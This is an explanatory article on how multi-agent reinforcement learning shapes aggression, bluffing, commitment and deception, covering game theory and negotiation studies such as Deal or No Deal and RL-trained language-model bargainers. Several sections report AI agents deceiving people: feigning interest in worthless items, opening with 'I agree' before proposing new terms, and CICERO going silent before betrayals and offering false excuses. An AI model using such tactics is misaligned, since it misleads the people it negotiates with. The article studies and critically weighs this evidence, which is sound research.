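# Aggression, deception and commitment in agents trained against other agents

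## Training against other agents, and the behaviours that can emerge

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error alongside other decision-makers, such as opponents in a game or counterparts in a negotiation. Researchers have used it to build strong players of Go, poker, the computer strategy game StarCraft II and Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. More recently, they have used it to train language models to bargain. Some of the resulting agents hold out stubbornly, bluff, mislead, or commit to a course of action and leave the other side to adapt. Others learn to cooperate, sometimes with partners they have never met. Which behaviours emerge depends heavily on what the designers reward and which agents they choose as opponents during training.

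### A training loop, step by step

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. It is usually a neural network that takes the agent's observations as input and outputs a probability for each available action. *Reward* is a number the designers assign to what happens, such as +1 for a win or the value of the goods a negotiator ends up with.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), an agent plays a game, drawing its moves from its current policy. When the game ends, the training program adds up the reward. A learning algorithm then changes the network slightly, so that moves become more likely if they led to more reward than usual and less likely if they led to less. A large system may repeat this process millions of times.

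In *self-play*, an agent trains against a current or past copy of itself. In *population-based training*, many different agents train together, and each plays against a varied set of the others. The choice matters because the algorithm measures only the reward a move earned against the opponent the agent faced, not whether the move is good in general.

### Two games and their equilibria

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess or two-player poker. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Negotiation is the standard example, because each side wants the larger share but both lose if they don't reach a deal.

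In both kinds of game, a *best response* is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only its own. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy also guarantees a known minimum average result against any opponent. Equilibrium policies in mixed-motive games have no such guarantee, and two small examples show why.

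In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player either cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* reports that the most common payoffs for the game in the literature are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3. When the same players meet repeatedly, the payoffs must also make steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other. These values meet that condition, because over two rounds each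 player gets 6 from cooperating and 5 from taking turns.

*Chicken* takes its name from two drivers who head straight for each other. Whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves they crash.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Go straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken has the same payoff ordering as the prisoner's dilemma, except that the two worst results are swapped. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026), which evaluates models on a suite of small games, lists cooperating alone as the worst result in the prisoner's dilemma and mutual defection as the worst in Chicken. A player in Chicken who is sure that the other will not yield therefore does best to yield.

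Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability q. Going straight then earns +1 with probability 1 − q and −10 with probability q, which averages 1 − 11q. Swerving averages −q. Going straight therefore earns 1 − 10q more on average, which is zero when q is one in ten. Chicken with these payoffs thus has three equilibria. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) lists the same three. In two of them, one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. In the third, each driver independently swerves with probability nine in ten, so they crash in one game in a hundred and average −0.1 each.

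An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and when a game has several, the definition does not determine which player does better. Coordination can improve the outcome. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes a version of Chicken, with different payoffs, in which players who randomise independently each get about 4.66 on average. A mediator who privately tells each driver what to do, and never tells both to go straight, raises this average to 5, and neither driver gains by disobeying.

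### Whom the agent trains against

We can predict what a simple learner will do in Chicken from the sign of 1 − 10q, where q is the probability that its partner goes straight. When the expression is positive, going straight has the higher expected payoff and the algorithm makes it more probable; when it is negative, the same is true of swerving. What the learner does therefore depends on how often its partner goes straight.

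A *fixed partner* has a policy that does not change while the agent learns. The agent can treat the partner as part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent methods work. The same algorithm and reward can produce opposite behaviours depending on the partner. An agent trained against a driver who always swerves learns never to yield, because the advantage of going straight is +1. If the driver always goes straight, that advantage is −9 and the agent learns always to yield. The drawback is that the agent learns to exploit its partner's particular weaknesses, which other opponents may not share.

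When the partner is a copy, q is the agent's own probability of going straight. The reward pushes this probability towards one in ten, whether it starts above or below that. If the learning steps are small, self-play in Chicken therefore settles on the random equilibrium, in which the two copies occasionally crash.

*Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games without hidden information, but in games with hidden information or mixed motives it can cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that trains only against its latest copy learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, and a new opponent could easily beat it at any point. The usual remedy is to keep using older versions in training. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that AlphaGo Zero, for instance,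 generated its training games with the best version so far.

Training against a population of agents takes this remedy further. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats self-play and population methods as settings of one scheme, defined by a set of policies and the odds that each will meet each of the others. Plain self-play is the setting in which the agent always meets its newest copy. Spreading the odds over more policies makes the agent cope with variety. In Chicken, the agent learns whichever move has the higher average payoff against the population. If one partner in twenty always goes straight and the rest swerve, going straight does better by 0.5 on average, so the agent learns aggression. If one partner in five always goes straight, swerving does better by 1, so it learns to give way. Designers can also choose the population deliberately. DeepMind trained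 AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a league that included *exploiters*, agents whose task was to find weaknesses in the others.

Some designers tie the partner's policy, or the agent's own, to human play. They train a network to predict what people did in recorded games, then use it as a training partner (as with the Deal or No Deal negotiators) or as a starting point for further training (as with CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy program). The agent then learns to deal with people's language and customs, whereas two copies trained only with each other might develop their own conventions. It also learns the best response to people's weaknesses, so in a game of chicken where the recorded drivers nearly always swerve, it learns to go straight because that earns more reward.

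The last kind of partner is an opponent that is also learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, explains that this is difficult because when one agent's strategy changes, so does the best strategy for every other agent. Most training doesn't account for this. A *naive learner* improves its own reward step by step and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, even though that player is changing too.

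Suppose two naive learners play Chicken, and one starts by going straight 8% of the time and the other 12%. Going straight has an advantage of −0.2 for the first learner, so it goes straight less often, and +0.2 for the second, so it goes straight more often. The gap widens until the first always swerves and the second always goes straight. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports this result for naive learners, with small differences in their initial parameters deciding which role each one takes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners both end up always defecting, because defecting has a positive advantage however often the opponent defects.

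So the same update rule produces a mild agent that randomises when it plays its copy, but one aggressive agent and one that yields when two separate learners play each other. An agent that takes the other's learning into account can also exploit this rule. For example, a driver who always goes straight will teach a naive learner to swerve. Choosing actions for their effect on what the opponent will learn is called *opponent shaping*.

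### What an observer can measure

Describing an agent as "aggressive" or "deceptive" can lead observers to guess about its inner life. They can avoid this by defining each word in terms of something they can count.

*Aggression* means pressing for a larger share, or harming a rival, at the risk of a worse outcome for both. In a negotiation, the signs are that the agent reaches agreement less often but gets a larger share when it does. Both measures are needed because an agent that garbles its offers will also reach agreement less often. In Chicken, the equivalent measures are how often the agent goes straight and how often it crashes.

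*Bluffing* is acting as if one's hidden position were stronger than it is, in a game whose rules allow it. The clearest example is a bet on a hand that would lose if both players showed their cards. An observer who can see the cards can count such bets exactly.

*Deception*, which means sending signals that lead another party to a false belief that benefits the sender, is harder to count. The natural measure is the number of false statements, which requires a record of what the sender privately valued or planned at the time. The Deal or No Deal negotiators provide a clear case when they feign interest in an item and later "concede" it, because the researchers know what every item was worth to each side. But counting false statements can overstate deception, because a language model may misstate its own position through incompetence. It can also understate deception, because a sender can mislead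 with silence or carefully chosen truths. A stronger test also checks whether the other party changed its behaviour and whether the sender gained from the change.

*Commitment* is holding to a course whatever the other side does, so that it must adapt. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a formal version in which each agent may restrict itself to a subset of its possible actions before the game begins. In Chicken, a driver who visibly gives up the option of swerving wins, because the other's best response is to yield. In the prisoner's dilemma, no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation. If a player commits to cooperating, the other can defect and take 5, and a player who commits to defecting gets 1. A conditional commitment ("I will cooperate if you do") might lead to mutual cooperation, but the paper points out that such schemes require agents to reveal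 their commitment strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical.

A trained network usually makes no formal pledge, so an observer looks for commitment in its behaviour. The observer can vary the other side's offers, threats or concessions and record how much the agent's behaviour changes. If it hardly changes, the agent is in effect committed. Whether this benefits the agent depends on whether the other side notices and gives way.

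*Robust cooperation* is cooperation that holds with unfamiliar partners and that others cannot easily exploit. A good score against training partners is no evidence of it. If we run the Chicken experiment with naive learners twice and pair the drivers who learned to go straight, one from each run, both score −10 in every game, even though each had a perfect record against its training partner.

The obvious test is to pair agents with others they did not train with. *RPM* (2022) does this by placing one agent among seven pretrained background agents and recording its score. The best strategy for that agent is aggressive ("hawk") in the Chicken scenario, but cooperative in the paper's version of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters get the big prize only if both go for it. A high score therefore shows that an agent copes with unfamiliar agents, but an observer still has to look at its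 behaviour to see whether it scored well through aggression or cooperation.

Testing the other half of the definition requires a different experiment, in which researchers freeze the agent's policy, train a new opponent against it, and measure how much the opponent earns. An agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma earns 3 points a round with others like itself, but 0 against an opponent that has learned to defect every round, since the agent never retaliates.

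### Where a behaviour comes from

Researchers often write that a behaviour "emerged" in training, which usually means only that nobody programmed it directly. The behaviour may have come from the reward, human training data, planning during play, or another source.

The Chicken learner shows that reward alone can produce aggressive behaviour. It has seen no human examples and does not look ahead, yet it learns to refuse to swerve when its partners yield. RL can also favour boldness because it usually maximises the average result. Dharna and colleagues use this to explain why experts found the play of some poker and Diplomacy programs uncomfortably risky. They argue that people tend to give extra weight to the worst case, while the programs sought the highest expected return. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the impressions of expert players and the programs' developers, not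 on a controlled comparison.

A network that starts by imitating people may reproduce their excuses and threats before it has received any reward. Many game-playing systems also add a layer that searches ahead or screens candidate moves during play, and this layer can produce behaviour that the network alone would never show. According to an expert player involved in its development, CICERO went silent towards players it was about to betray because a filter rejected the honest messages it had drafted, and its later excuses about not having seen a message in time presumably came from the human games it had learned from.

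Researchers need extra experiments to tell the origins apart. They can test the imitation network before any RL to see whether it already shows the behaviour. They can switch off the planner or the filter and play the same games again. They can also retrain with a different reward, or with the same reward and different partners. The behaviour may still have more than one origin, since RL can strengthen a habit learned through imitation.

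## Deal or No Deal: negotiators trained against an imitation of people

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017) trained neural networks to haggle in English over books, hats and balls. The networks practised against a fixed model that imitated human bargainers. The researchers reported that the trained networks bargained harder than the imitation model and had learned to deceive. Other researchers later reused the game with different rewards and training partners, and their experiments help show how much of this behaviour came from the partner.

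### The game and the human data

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items and must agree, by typing messages, who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, and each player's values add up to 10 points. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some to both, so they can't both score 10. After ten turns a player may end the talk without a deal, and then both score 0. They also score 0 if they finish talking but enter different divisions of the items.

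A player who cares only about points should accept any deal worth more than 0 if the alternative is no deal, but people don't always behave this way.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform held 5,808 of these negotiations. They reached a deal in 80.1% of them and averaged 6.0 points. Facebook paid 15 cents per negotiation, plus 5 cents for a perfect score, so a worker who turned down a mediocre deal lost points but no money.

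### Imitation, reinforcement learning and rollouts

Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the workers. Given one player's values and the conversation so far, it predicted the next word. When the conversation ended, it also predicted the division the players had agreed on. This model wrote fluent English but was too willing to compromise.

In the second stage, one copy of the imitation model learned by RL while negotiating with another copy that never changed. After each simulated negotiation, every word the learner had produced received credit of 0.95ⁿ × (r − μ), where n is the number of words after it, r is the learner's score and μ is its average score so far. Words near the end therefore got the most credit or blame. The learner went through 4,086 simulated negotiations. After every four RL updates, it received one update of ordinary imitation training to keep its English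 intact.

The researchers kept the partner fixed because the language drifted away from English when they updated both networks. *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, Facebook's announcement of the work, explains that the agents developed their own language for negotiating. Lewis and colleagues call their method self-play, but they never trained the partner beyond the imitation stage. The learner was therefore moving towards a best response to one particular model of a person, which bargained rather softly.

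The third ingredient was planning during the negotiation, with a method called *rollouts*. Before each message, the agent drafts 10 candidates. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times and works out how many points it would get. It then sends the candidate with the highest average. The network learned to predict both players' words, so the agent can write both sides of the simulation itself. But the simulated partner is learned from the same human dialogues as the partner in RL training, so if the model is wrong about how people react to pressure, the planner will be wrong too.

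### Harder bargaining and fewer deals

The researchers tested four agents on scenarios held back from training, first against the imitation model and then against people who believed they were talking to other people.

| Agent | Average vs. imitation model | Deals with imitation model | Points per deal with people | Deals with people | Average with people, all talks | People's average, all talks |
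|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 6.2 | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| RL | 7.1 | 89.9% | 6.4 | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 7.1 | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| RL + rollouts | 8.3 | 94.4% | 8.0 | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Tougher bargaining had no visible downside against the imitation model. The agent with both RL and rollouts scored far more than the imitation-only agent and also closed more deals.

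Against people, the same agent scored 8.0 on agreed deals, compared with 6.2 for simple imitation, but its agreement rate was 57.2% instead of 76.5%. Its average over all talks was therefore 4.6 (8.0 × 0.572), compared with 4.7 for simple imitation. The table has no margins of error, so these two averages are best treated as a tie. The people who faced the tougher agent did clearly worse, averaging 4.2 instead of 5.8. The agent was aggressive by the measures given earlier.

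Part of the rise from 6.2 to 8.0 may come from middling deals being replaced by failed talks. The average covers only agreed deals, so it leaves out talks that collapsed, including any in which an agent more willing to compromise would have settled for 5 or 6 points.

Against people, rollouts without RL had the highest average score (5.2), and RL without rollouts had the lowest (4.3). Planning helped even with a flawed model of the partner. RL on its own added only 0.2 points per deal and lowered the agreement rate by about nine percentage points.

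Lewis and colleagues blame the simulated partner, an imitation model that didn't capture how often people preferred 0 points to giving in to an opponent who wouldn't compromise. The agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the model than on people. They were like a Chicken player who trained against a driver who usually swerves and then met drivers who often don't.

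Facebook claimed in its announcement that its best agent matched human negotiators. The agent slightly outscored the people it faced, 4.6 to 4.2. But people bargaining with each other had averaged 6.0, so the agent matched its partners largely because their scores were lower too.

One of the printed dialogues shows the agent holding out. The pool was one book, one hat and three balls. The agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing, while the person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent offered the balls in return for the book and the hat. The person refused, asked for the book and offered everything else. The agent replied "Ok" but repeated its original demand. The person checked that all the balls were included and accepted, which gave the agent 10 points and the person 6.

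Lewis and colleagues present this as stubbornness, and the agent didn't move. However, the person's own proposal would have given the agent 4 points and the person only 3, so both did better because the agent held out. This agent's deals with people also wasted less in general. In 82.4% of them, neither side could have gained without the other losing, compared with 66.2% for the imitation model. The drawback of its stubbornness was that some talks produced no deal at all.

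### How strong is the evidence of deception?

Lewis and colleagues write that their agents learned to deceive "without any explicit human design, simply by trying to achieve their goals". Their evidence is the feigned interest in worthless items mentioned earlier. They report "numerous cases" of this but give no rate, and they print one example.

In that example, the pool was four books, two hats and one ball. The agent valued each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. It first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball was worth nothing to them. The agent then asked for only the hats, leaving the books and the ball to the person, who agreed. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

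The agent's opening demand implied that it valued the books, but it never said so. The person made the clearest false statement in the dialogue, since the printed values show that the ball was worth something to them. Someone counting false statements would therefore conclude that the person was deceptive and the agent was not.

It's also unclear whether the opening demand changed anything. The person might have accepted the final deal if the agent had proposed it at once. A learner could also make the same demand without any scheme, because it gets 10 points whether it receives the hats alone or the hats and the books, and asking for the books doesn't reduce its reward if the partner doesn't mind. To show that the demand works as a feint, researchers would need to check whether the trained agents ask for worthless items more often than the imitation model does, and whether they get better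 deals when they do.

The origin of the behaviour is uncertain too. The printed example comes from the agent that had both RL and rollouts, so it can't show which was responsible. Lewis and colleagues give a reason to suspect the rollout planner. The workers were generally honest, so the imitation model assigns a low probability to a deceptive sentence, but the planner will still choose it if the simulated conversations end well. But Facebook's announcement describes feigned interest as a tactic "that people use regularly". If that is true, the network could have learned it through imitation alone.

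There is better evidence about the source of another misleading tactic. The agents sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then proposed something new, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this happened because such phrases usually came at the end of the human dialogues, where the other side rarely argued further. Opening with "I agree" would make an offer look more likely to succeed in the agent's simulations. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) reports that agents passed off new deals as restatements of an agreement only when they used rollouts. RL alone didn't produce the behaviour, which came from the planner exploiting a quirk in its model of people.

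Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later measured deception in this game in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They used a language model to estimate a listener's beliefs before and after a conversation, then scored how far the speaker had moved those beliefs from the truth. Eight language models played Deal or No Deal without being told to deceive, and their average scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

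### Separating strategy from wording

The agent's stubbornness might have been partly a language problem. In the original system, RL changed the whole network, which controlled both what the agent demanded and how it phrased the demand. An agent that has lost most of its vocabulary will repeat itself whatever its strategy.

Yarats and Lewis tested a network with two stages, one that chooses the gist of the next message and one that puts it into words. They applied RL only to the first stage. The agent sent the same message twice in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for an agent trained in the older way. This suggests that some of the repetition was a fault in the wording. But the measure counts only identical messages, so it would miss an agent that rephrased the same demand every turn. In talks with people, RL raised the new agent's average score from 5.42 to 6.26, but Yarats and Lewis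 give no agreement rates, so it is unknown whether RL also led to more failed deals.

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separates strategy from wording more sharply, and it does report agreement rates. Its system uses simple rules to turn each incoming message into a short code, such as propose(price=150). A network then chooses the code for the reply, and a third component finds a suitable sentence in the human dialogues and fills in the details. RL changes only the network that chooses codes, so it can't damage the English.

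They compared this agent with one that learned word by word, without the interleaved imitation training that Lewis and colleagues had used. Both trained against a fixed model that imitated people, and each agent's reward was the points it scored, or −1 if the negotiation failed. The word-by-word agent ended up choosing an offer and repeating a sentence such as "i need the ball". People rated it 1.7 out of 5 for human-like behaviour, compared with 2.8 for the agent that used codes.

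The clearer language barely helped the two sides agree. In Deal or No Deal, people reached a deal with the word-by-word agent in 33% of talks and with the code-based agent in 38%, compared with 78% with each other. The code-based agent averaged 3.3 points over all its talks, or almost 9 points per deal. In a second game, where a buyer and a seller haggled over goods advertised on Craigslist, the code-based agent reached a deal in only 22% of talks, compared with 91% between people. It had learned never to change its offer, so broken English can't be the main cause of the stubbornness.

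He and colleagues trace it to the partner, as Lewis and colleagues had done. The imitation model often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people became annoyed. This also explains why the −1 penalty had so little effect. An agent learns to avoid a penalty only if it sometimes receives it, and talks rarely fail with a partner that eventually gives in.

The reward also mattered. When He and colleagues trained the word-by-word agent against the same kind of partner but rewarded it for equal outcomes, it reached a deal with people in 79% of talks and averaged 5.7 points, against 5.9 for the people. An agent can score more by insisting when its partner is agreeable, but it learns to insist only if it is rewarded for its own score.

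The researchers also built a code-based agent that used imitation and a few handwritten rules, with no RL. It kept an estimate of what its partner valued. When they disagreed, it gave up the item with the lowest value to itself relative to its estimated value to the partner, and took one that it believed the partner didn't want. This agent reached a deal in 72% of its negotiations and averaged 5.2 points. The RL agent earned far fewer points from people than this agent did with its simple rule for small concessions, even though RL had maximised points directly.

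### Training against a partner that holds out

If the soft partner is the cause, training against a tougher one should produce a more flexible agent. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the same game.

Chawla and colleagues first showed that the imitation model conceded easily. In one simulated negotiation, it valued the hat at 7, each of three balls at 1 and the two books at nothing. An RL agent demanded the hat and all the balls, and the imitation model accepted the books, which gave it the same score as no deal. They argue that it had learned to agree however bad the terms were, because about 80% of the human dialogues ended in agreement.

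They also paired two agents trained in the standard way, each of which had learned to expect a partner that gives in. In the example they print, the agents restated their demands until they ran out of turns, and both scored 0. One agent valued each of the two hats at 3, the other valued each of the two balls at 3, and both valued the single book at 2. If the first had taken the hats, the second had taken the balls, and either had taken the book, the agent with the book would have scored 8 and the other 6.

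The main experiment combined two rewards with three training partners. One reward was the agent's own points, and the other was a "fair" reward borrowed from an economic model of how people dislike unequal outcomes. If the agent gets x points and its partner gets y, the fair reward is x − 0.75 × |x − y|. The agent's reward is 7 for a 10–6 split and 8 for an 8–8 split, so it does better by giving up two points to make the outcome equal.

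The three training partners, all kept fixed, were the imitation model, an agent already trained with the fair reward, and an agent already trained to maximise its own points. The researchers ended any talk that reached 20 messages and gave both sides 0. The self-interested partner therefore didn't have to walk away to leave the agent in training with 0, because it could keep insisting on its terms until the talk reached the limit.

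Each of the six agents then had roughly 100 conversations with people. The table shows the three that were rewarded for their own points.

| Training partner | Agent's average | Person's average | Agent's points per deal | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 6.96 | 19.8% |
| Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 6.88 | 24.4% |
| Self-interested agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 6.54 | 9.7% |

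Training against the self-interested partner roughly halved the failure rate compared with the standard method. Chawla and colleagues explain that the agent had experienced the consequences of deadlock and learned to give way to avoid it. In one negotiation, the agent first asked for the ball and the only book, then gave up its claim to the book and settled for the ball and two of the three hats. It got 7 points, and the person, who valued only the book, got 10.

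The agent earned 6.54 points per deal, close to the 6.85 that people earned from the same deals. It did not learn to give in every time, although the Chicken example suggests that an agent trained against an unyielding partner might. A likely reason is that bargaining, unlike Chicken, allows partial concessions, and the self-interested partner would accept some of them.

The evidence that training with the tougher partner raised the agent's own score is weaker, because the agents' average scores didn't differ significantly. The effects on the failure rate and on people's scores were significant, and people scored about 1.5 points more with this agent than with the standard one. Training with a selfish reward and a stubborn partner therefore produced an agent that was much better for people to negotiate with and apparently did no worse itself.

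The three agents with the fair reward failed to reach a deal in only 5% to 6% of talks, whichever partner they had trained against. Changing the reward therefore worked at least as well as changing the training partner for reaching agreement, although people reported liking the self-interested agent trained against the tough partner almost as much as the fair agents.

Chawla and colleagues also played the agents against each other. The self-interested agents trained with soft partners tended to exploit the fair agents but scored very poorly against agents like themselves. The self-interested agent trained against the tough partner did well against the whole group. This is some evidence of robust cooperation, although all six agents started from the same imitation model.

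The study by Chawla and colleagues has other limits. In nearly 30% of the talks with people, the two sides entered different final deals, mostly by mistake, and the researchers corrected these by hand or discarded them. Lewis and colleagues had counted a talk as agreed only if both entries matched, so some of their failures may have been mistakes too. The failure rates in the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable. Each person met an agent only once, so nobody could build up a reputation or take revenge later. When Chawla and colleagues tried to train one agent against varied partners, the training became unstable, so their results cover only agents that learned against a single fixed partner.

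### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers can now use a language model as the simulated person. This fixes the broken English, but the model still behaves differently from a real person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares real people with language models playing users. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%. The paper concludes that these simulators create an "easy mode" for the agents that developers test on them.

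*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) finds that language models tend to make concessions and propose deals the other side will accept, while people pay more attention to fairness. The two can earn similar amounts overall, so a developer who checks only the average score may miss the difference.

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) gives an example of what such a partner will accept. A language model acting as a buyer offered $350, and the seller, another language model, refused and asked for $375. The buyer then offered less than $350 and still got a deal. According to the paper, moves like this would stall with a human seller. Training newer language models to negotiate by RL against such a seller would create the same problem, because the reward would teach the buyer to repeat the move.

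## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to negotiate

Three studies used RL to train language models to bargain, rewarding them for the terms they obtained. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a buyer to haggle over goods listed on Amazon. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, trained a much smaller model on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal and scheduling meetings. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) trained a buyer, a seller and a model that played both roles, and measured how honest each became.

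Broken language could partly explain why the Deal or No Deal negotiators were stubborn, but it can't explain why these models were, because they wrote fluent English before training began. It is harder to tell whether these models learned to lie or only to hold firm.

### Firmness and lying

In a negotiation over price, each side's *reservation price* is the limit beyond which it does better to walk away. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer can get elsewhere for $2 and the seller can sell elsewhere for $1. Both gain from any price in between. The $1 gap between the two limits is the *surplus*. To compare deals on rice with deals on more expensive goods, the researchers divide each side's gain by the surplus to get its *normalised* share. At $1.80, the seller's share is 0.8 and the buyer's is 0.2.

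Suppose the buyer offers $1.40 and the seller holds out for more. The seller can refuse without making any claim. It can call $1.80 its final offer, which is an attempt to commit and turns out to be true if the seller sticks to it. Or it can say that it would lose money below $1.80, which is false, because its limit is $1. If the buyer believes this and pays more, the seller has deceived the buyer. All three replies may lead to a sale at $1.80, and a reward based on the price would be 0.8 each time.

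### Rewards and training partners

All three studies started from Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| | Liu and colleagues | Hua and colleagues | Miceli-Barone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Role | Buyer | One side in each of six tasks | Buyer, seller or both |
| Training partner | Fixed, untrained copy | Not identified | Fixed, untrained copy, or its current self |
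| Reward for a deal | Share of the surplus | Quality of the terms, from 0 to 1 | Share of the surplus |
| Reward for no deal | 0 | Usually 0 | 0 |

None of these rewards depended on whether the agent had told the truth.

Hua and colleagues gave their model a single numerical reward at the end of each negotiation. For a buyer of second-hand goods on Craigslist, the reward rises from 0 at the listed price to 1 at the buyer's private target price, and stays at 1 below that. In Deal or No Deal, the reward rises most steeply around the score the agent would get from a fair and efficient division, so extra points are worth less once the agent has done much better than that. Both designs weaken the incentive to get as much as possible from the other side, but neither rewards the agent for leaving the other side better off.

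The paper doesn't identify the opponents the model trained against, though the software could connect it to local models, commercial models or scripted programs. It also doesn't name the three opponents used in the final tests. Readers therefore can't tell whether the behaviour came from training against a fixed opponent or one that was also learning, or whether the test opponents had also been used in training.

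### Tougher offers, with and without deadlock

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the seller was an untrained language model that could refuse offers, and the software blocked any sale below the seller's cost. The buyer had six turns to reach a deal and received a reward of −1 if it ever offered more than its budget. For some products the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's budget, so the buyer's best choice was to leave without a deal.

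The buyer's strategy changed several times over 60 updates, each based on 512 negotiations. It opened close to its budget at first, but during the first 12 updates it learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus rose. Between updates 12 and 20 it opened so low that the seller kept refusing. The talks grew longer, the deal rate fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stalled because the failed talks cancelled out the occasional bargain. Over the next ten updates the buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate rose again. After that it opened lower again, but the deal rate held at about 90%.

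The researchers attribute the last phase to persuasive language because the talks became longer while deals stayed common. This would also happen if the buyer had learned to make a series of small concessions that the seller tends to accept. Repeating the same offers with neutral messages would help separate the two explanations.

The period of deadlock matters more for explaining what makes an agent stubborn. Unlike Facebook's imitation model, this seller walked away often enough for the buyer to learn that insisting could lose it the deal, and the buyer moderated its demands. The same happened when Chawla and colleagues used a self-interested partner. But the buyer learned only how much it could demand from this particular seller, and then demanded almost that much. On 128 products not used in training, its average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77 and its deal rate from 73% to 92%. When it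 made a deal, it took 84% of the surplus.

Hua and colleagues saw a similar shift in opening offers. The share of buyers' opening offers that were below their target price rose from 3% before training to 78% after. In one Craigslist negotiation, the listed price was $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275, for a reward of 0. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250, and settled at $190, for a reward of 1.

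The untrained model almost never opened with a low offer, which left RL little to reinforce, so the researchers first had to train it to imitate example negotiations. Imitation raised the share of low opening offers to 71%. RL then lowered the opening offers further and made the model concede more slowly.

Explicit rejections also rose after training, from 0–3% of actions to about 14% in Deal or No Deal and 20% in a task where a worker and a recruiter negotiate a job contract. The next table shows the percentage of messages that contained phrases of commitment, such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable", and the percentage that contained courteous language.

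| Task | Firm, before | Firm, after | Polite, before | Polite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing camping supplies | 1% | 11% | 16% | 59% |
| Craigslist | 3% | 23% | 53% | 51% |
| Job contract | 2% | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| Deal or No Deal | 2% | 2% | 8% | 36% |

Hua and colleagues call this style "polite commitment". The Craigslist figure is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 13.3% for a similar set of phrases. The percentages also measure only wording, not whether the agent keeps to its position, so an agent that announces a final offer and then improves it would score just as high. In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, the model rejected more proposals without using firm language more often.

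Firmer bargaining didn't always lead to fewer agreements. In Deal or No Deal, the model trained by RL failed to reach a deal in 0.5% of games, compared with 4.5% for a version trained only by imitation. In the scheduling task, the agent booked a meeting in 74% of talks, compared with 92% for a model that had not trained on scheduling, but it got its user's favourite available slot in 38% of talks instead of 16%. Only the scheduling agent fits the earlier definition of aggression, since it risked more failures to get better terms.

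Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured the effect on prices most directly. In their game, the buyer and seller each send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The researchers trained each agent with two RL algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. Under both, the agent plays each scenario 16 times, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above average. CISPO places looser limits on how far one update can change the policy.

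The trained buyer lowered the average price by about 0.45 of the surplus with either algorithm, which would be 45 cents for the rice. The trained seller raised the price by 0.35 with GRPO and 0.47 with CISPO. However, the CISPO seller's deal rate fell by 28 percentage points and its average profit rose by only 0.18 of the surplus, compared with 13 points and 0.31 for the GRPO seller.

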